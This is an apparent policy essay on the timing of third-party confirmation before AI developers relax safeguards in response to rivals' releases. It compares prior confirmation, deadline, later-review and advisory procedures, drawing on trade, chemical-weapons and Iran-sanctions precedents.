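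This is only a rough guide to what a developer would lose. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even if it is too small to be statistically meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which led at the end of the period, scored 161.29. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days later and scored 161.00. Another 0.3 points would have counted as a change of leader, although hardly any customer would have noticed the difference. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, so the dates on which the lead changed can move.

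The figure also covers individual models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI replaced it with o1, which led for another 98, so a competitor had more than six months to catch up with OpenAI. A rival's system can meet a relaxation trigger without leading the index. GLM-5.2 scored more than eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro, but companies could still lose customers to it.

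Other measures give a much longer period. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. If a response stayed worthwhile for seven months, a finding that took 30 days would leave 86% of the response's value, and one that took 60 days would leave 72%. If a rival has published its model's weights, the outside world has changed permanently, and a month's wait is a small part of the time in which a response could matter.

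Some of the time can also pass before the confirmer starts, while a rival prepares to disclose a risk. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic took the full 30 days and a competitor had no reliable information until then, most of the seven weeks would be gone before anyone asked for a finding.

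### Lost revenue and lost safety

By waiting, the developer loses mostly money. OpenAI may relax its safeguards under section 4.3 only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the best case, then, relaxing them leaves the public about as safe as before, while OpenAI spends less on monitoring and turns away fewer customers. If the finding about the rival is wrong, waiting protects the public from an unjustified relaxation.

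Waiting can also reduce safety if OpenAI's filters keep hospitals from finding their own weak points while attackers use a rival's tool. But OpenAI could give vetted hospitals more access on the first day, without waiting for a finding about the rival. The remaining harm to safety is mostly indirect, since it comes from a careful company having less money and influence, and a few weeks seem unlikely to change either much.

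Delay has the opposite effect at Anthropic, because its commitment to match safe competitors doesn't apply until the evidence is available. A slow confirmer would save Anthropic money but leave the public somewhat less safe.

One might think that a confirmer could be so slow that OpenAI should be allowed to relax first and ask later. A simple comparison suggests otherwise. Suppose a claim about a rival is correct with probability a. Each day of relaxation does b worth of good if the claim is correct and h worth of harm if it isn't. The confirmer takes d days and gets the answer right. Whether OpenAI relaxes at once or waits, its safeguards will be the same after d days, so relaxing at once is worth

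d × [ab − (1 − a)h]

compared with waiting. If the expression in brackets is negative, a longer delay makes relaxing first even worse. In the invented example in which the developer was right about a third of the time, waiting is better whenever a day of mistaken relaxation does more than half as much harm as a day of justified relaxation does good. A slow confirmer is a good reason to look for a faster one, but it does not change which of the two procedures is better.

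A developer receives most of b and suffers little of h, so it may reach a different answer from the public. The formula also assumes that the harm stops when the safeguards return, but the harm often continues.

### When a late report supports cooperation

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, give an argument in favour of delay. They study partners who work together repeatedly but see only noisy signs of each other's effort. If the partners are patient enough, they can cooperate better when these signs reach them late and in batches.

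Suppose an alarm rings in 10% of months when both partners keep their promises and in 30% of months when one of them cheats. A month of cheating gains the cheater 1. If the partners check the alarm every month, the punishment has to be a loss of 5 to deter cheating, because cheating raises the chance of punishment by 20 percentage points. Honest partners then lose 0.5 a month on average to false alarms.

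Suppose nobody sees the alarm's record until the end of the quarter, and the partners punish each other only if it rang in all three months. One month of cheating raises the chance of three alarms from 0.1% to 0.3%, so the punishment has to be a loss of 500. Honest partners still lose 0.5 on average to false alarms, but only once a quarter instead of every month, because a single threat deters cheating in all three months.

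This works only if the partners don't know what is on the record. If they learned at the end of January that the alarm hadn't rung, both could cheat in February knowing that no punishment could follow in March. Agreeing to react slowly to information that everyone has would not have the same effect.

The argument applies only weakly to a confirmer ruling on a public release. Competitors would have plenty of other information during the delay, because users publish jailbreaks and test results within days of a launch. The punishment in the example also has to be a hundred times as large. For AI developers, this would mean threatening to drop far more of their safeguards, and the public would suffer if they ever carried out the threat. In the model, someone holds back information that already exists, whereas a confirmer would spend much of the delay gathering it.

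The delay could apply to small, ambiguous signs that only the confirmer can see, such as gaps in several companies' monitoring records. A confirmer might review these signs every quarter without telling the other developers about each one, much as Compte's result suggested. It should still warn the company concerned immediately, and the government too if the gap is dangerous. Neither warning has to reach the competitors whose reactions the delay is meant to restrain.

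Waiting also gives new evidence time to appear. xAI published its account of Grok 4's filters six weeks after the launch, so a confirmer that ruled within 30 days would not have seen it.

### Timing in trade, chemical weapons and sanctions

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules set deadlines for nearly every step of a dispute. A panel should normally report within six months, an appeal should take at most 90 days, and the losing government should usually comply within 15 months. The winner may ask for permission to retaliate only after that. Large cases take much longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in October 2004 and received permission to impose tariffs on about $7.5 billion of imports a year in October 2019. The permission covered continuing harm but not harm done during the preceding 15 years. AI developers are unlikely to accept such a slow procedure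 for a product that might be obsolete in six months.

A government can now also stop a case altogether. The WTO's appeal body has too few judges to hear new cases, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. Under a law passed in 2021, the EU can retaliate without final WTO approval if a panel has found in its favour, the other side has blocked the case by appealing, and that side won't agree to arbitration instead. The law skips only the appeal stage, so the EU still needs an independent finding before it can act. That seems a sensible approach when the body responsible for confirming a violation is blocked.

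Trade law also allows a government to impose an emergency tariff for up to 200 days, based on preliminary evidence, if it fears damage that would be difficult to repair. The government must refund the money if the full investigation then finds no serious injury to its industry.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the global ban on these weapons, has worked quickly in some cases and slowly in others. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury on March 4, 2018, Britain invited OPCW inspectors to take their own samples. On April 12, 39 days after the attack, the OPCW reported that its laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the agent, but it did not say who was responsible. It had a cooperative host, access to the victims and a narrow question that it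 could answer by chemical analysis.

After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma on April 7, 2018, inspectors took two weeks to reach the site. They needed almost 11 months to conclude there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. In June 2018, member states gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

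Confirming that a rival has released a system is like the Salisbury case, and finding out what a downloadable model can do is too, to some extent. Deciding whether a rival's hidden monitoring was adequate looks more like Douma, because the accused developer holds the evidence. If a confirmer had to answer every question before publishing anything, the hardest question would delay all of its findings.

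In both cases, the accusers acted before the OPCW reported its findings. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over Salisbury, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week after the attack on Douma. The OPCW's findings later supported the accusers on the points it examined, but they came too late to have prevented a mistake.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept delay from blocking sanctions. A participant could notify the UN Security Council that it believed Iran was seriously failing to keep the deal. The UN's old sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and Britain gave notice on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

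The International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found in June that Iran was breaching its obligations to inspectors, but the three governments did not need this or any other finding. The procedure was quick because no outsider had to decide anything. Russia, China and Iran still refused to recognise the result. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, but most of the Council held that a country that had left the deal no longer had the right to use it, and the attempt failed.

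Copying the 30-day deadline for AI would set the wrong default. Restrictions on Iran returned when the deadline passed, but restrictions on OpenAI would lapse if it could relax them once a confirmer missed the deadline.

### Four procedures and one release

A developer could involve a confirmer in at least four ways. Under prior confirmation, it cannot relax until the confirmer has found that the trigger was met. Under a deadline rule, it can also relax if the confirmer hasn't answered in time. Under later review, it can relax at once but must undo the change if the confirmer finds against it. It could also ask for an opinion that it is free to ignore.

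GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because the dates are known. Suppose that on June 16, 2026, the day Z.ai released the model, a developer with a clause like OpenAI's claimed that the release met the clause's trigger for cyber risks. Suppose also that CAISI had agreed to act as confirmer and published its finding on July 17, the date of its actual report.

| Procedure | When the developer could relax | If CAISI had never reported |
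|---|---|---|
| Prior confirmation | July 17, if CAISI agreed | Not at all |
| Permission after 30 days of silence | July 16 | July 16 |
| Later review | June 16, with reversal from July 17 if CAISI disagreed | June 16, with no reversal |
| Non-binding opinion | June 16 | June 16 |

Waiting for prior confirmation would have delayed the developer's response by 31 days, leaving 37% of its value on the seven-week yardstick. If CAISI had announced its finding on July 8, when it finished its assessment, 55% would have remained. Requiring prior confirmation puts the whole risk of silence on the developer, even when the silence isn't its fault.

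Under the deadline rule, the developer could have relaxed its safeguards on July 16 because CAISI's report was not yet public. CAISI had finished its work eight days before the deadline and might have contradicted the developer the next morning. A deadline of any length, not just 30 days, invites this problem. A developer could submit several claims at once to a small institute and wait for the deadline to pass. An administration that wanted American companies to compete harder could tell the institute to say nothing. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports, though there is no sign that it did so for this reason.

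If review had come only after the developer loosened its safeguards, the outcome would have depended on which of its own models it had loosened them for. GLM-5.2's cyber scores might have justified looser filters on a model of similar strength, but hardly on one as strong as Mythos Preview. A developer that mistakenly loosened filters on such a strong model would have exposed the public to the added risk for 31 days, or for as long as it chose if CAISI had never reported.

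A non-binding opinion is closest to what developers have now, since any of them could cite CAISI's report. It doesn't delay them, but it can stop a pretext only by embarrassing the company afterwards. It could achieve more if it came before a decision by someone who can refuse. Anthropic will now commission an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. Since the Trust already votes on reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, it could request a review of the section comparing Anthropic with its competitors, wait about 30 days for the answer, and then vote. Anthropic says it will try to have complete outside reviews finished before its Board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

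### What cannot be put back

Later review seems a fair compromise if a reversal would restore the earlier situation, which depends on what the developer relaxed. If the developer responded to a rival's open-weight release by publishing its own weights, a finding against it a month later would achieve little because nobody can recall the copies, as Just Security points out in discussing bans on Chinese models. If it reduced its protection against theft and someone stole the weights in the second week, strengthening security in the fifth week would not get them back.

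Filters seem easier to restore, but a developer can't take back the answers users have already received, whereas a government can refund importers who paid a temporary tariff. If weaker filters gave one more dangerous person a week the help he was looking for, about four people would have it by the time the developer restored the filters after 31 days. One of them may need a year to use what he learned, so the harm might not become visible until long after the review.

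If some of the harm from mistakenly relaxing safeguards continues after they are restored, relaxing them before confirmation is worse than the formula implies. It may be much worse even if confirmation is quick, since someone can copy a file within a day. Releasing weights, weakening security against theft and opening access to the most dangerous biological capabilities should therefore require prior confirmation, however long it takes.

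Later review could be acceptable for smaller changes whose effects the developer can trace. For example, the developer might stop blocking certain security questions from businesses whose identity it has checked, and keep full records of what they ask. If the confirmer finds against it, the developer could look through those records, close accounts and warn likely targets. This wouldn't undo everything, but few people would be involved and the developer would know who they were.

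The Iranian procedure would be a useful addition if developers kept its original direction, in which inaction restores restrictions. If a developer relaxed its safeguards before the confirmer had reviewed the decision, the relaxation could expire after 30 days unless the confirmer had agreed to it by then. A confirmer that was short of staff or under political pressure could not prolong a mistake by doing nothing, and the developer would have a good reason to help it finish on time.

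### A rule for silence

Under OpenAI's clause, the developer should usually bear the risk that the confirmer says nothing, because it can limit that risk. It can prepare its evidence before making a claim, help pay for the confirmer through a common fund, and use vetted access to serve defenders in the meantime. The people an attack would harm probably don't know that the case exists, so they can't take such steps.

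The developer should have a remedy if a government or a rival has disabled the confirmer. The framework could name a second confirmer in advance, to take over if the first has not reported within, say, 30 days. The second could start from the first one's test results. This resembles the EU's approach to blocked appeals, since the developer would get a different judge but would still need one. The transfer would have to be automatic, because a developer that could choose when to switch could use that choice to seek a more lenient confirmer.

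At Anthropic, the same principle requires the opposite default, so the commitment to match competitors should take effect if the confirmer misses its deadline. Anthropic would probably object, fairly, that it can't match measures it knows nothing about, but it could match those that competitors have made public and delay the rest of the comparison.

A confirmer could also make silence less common by publishing its findings in stages. It could confirm the release on the first day and publish capability results within a week or two, as CAISI has shown is possible for models it can run or test freely. If those results were well below the threshold, the case would end without a long inquiry into the rival's safeguards. Results that supported the claim would leave the developer with an estimate of how much longer it had to wait.

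Much of the remaining work could happen before a rival releases a system. Developers could publish the tests they use for their own thresholds, and the confirmer could regularly run them on new models from every major company, so it would have recent results when a claim arrived. This would cost money even in years without a claim. Just Security's contributor estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models. That is three times what the AI Security and Innovation Act would provide, but very little compared with what the leading developers spend, and they would benefit from a faster answer.
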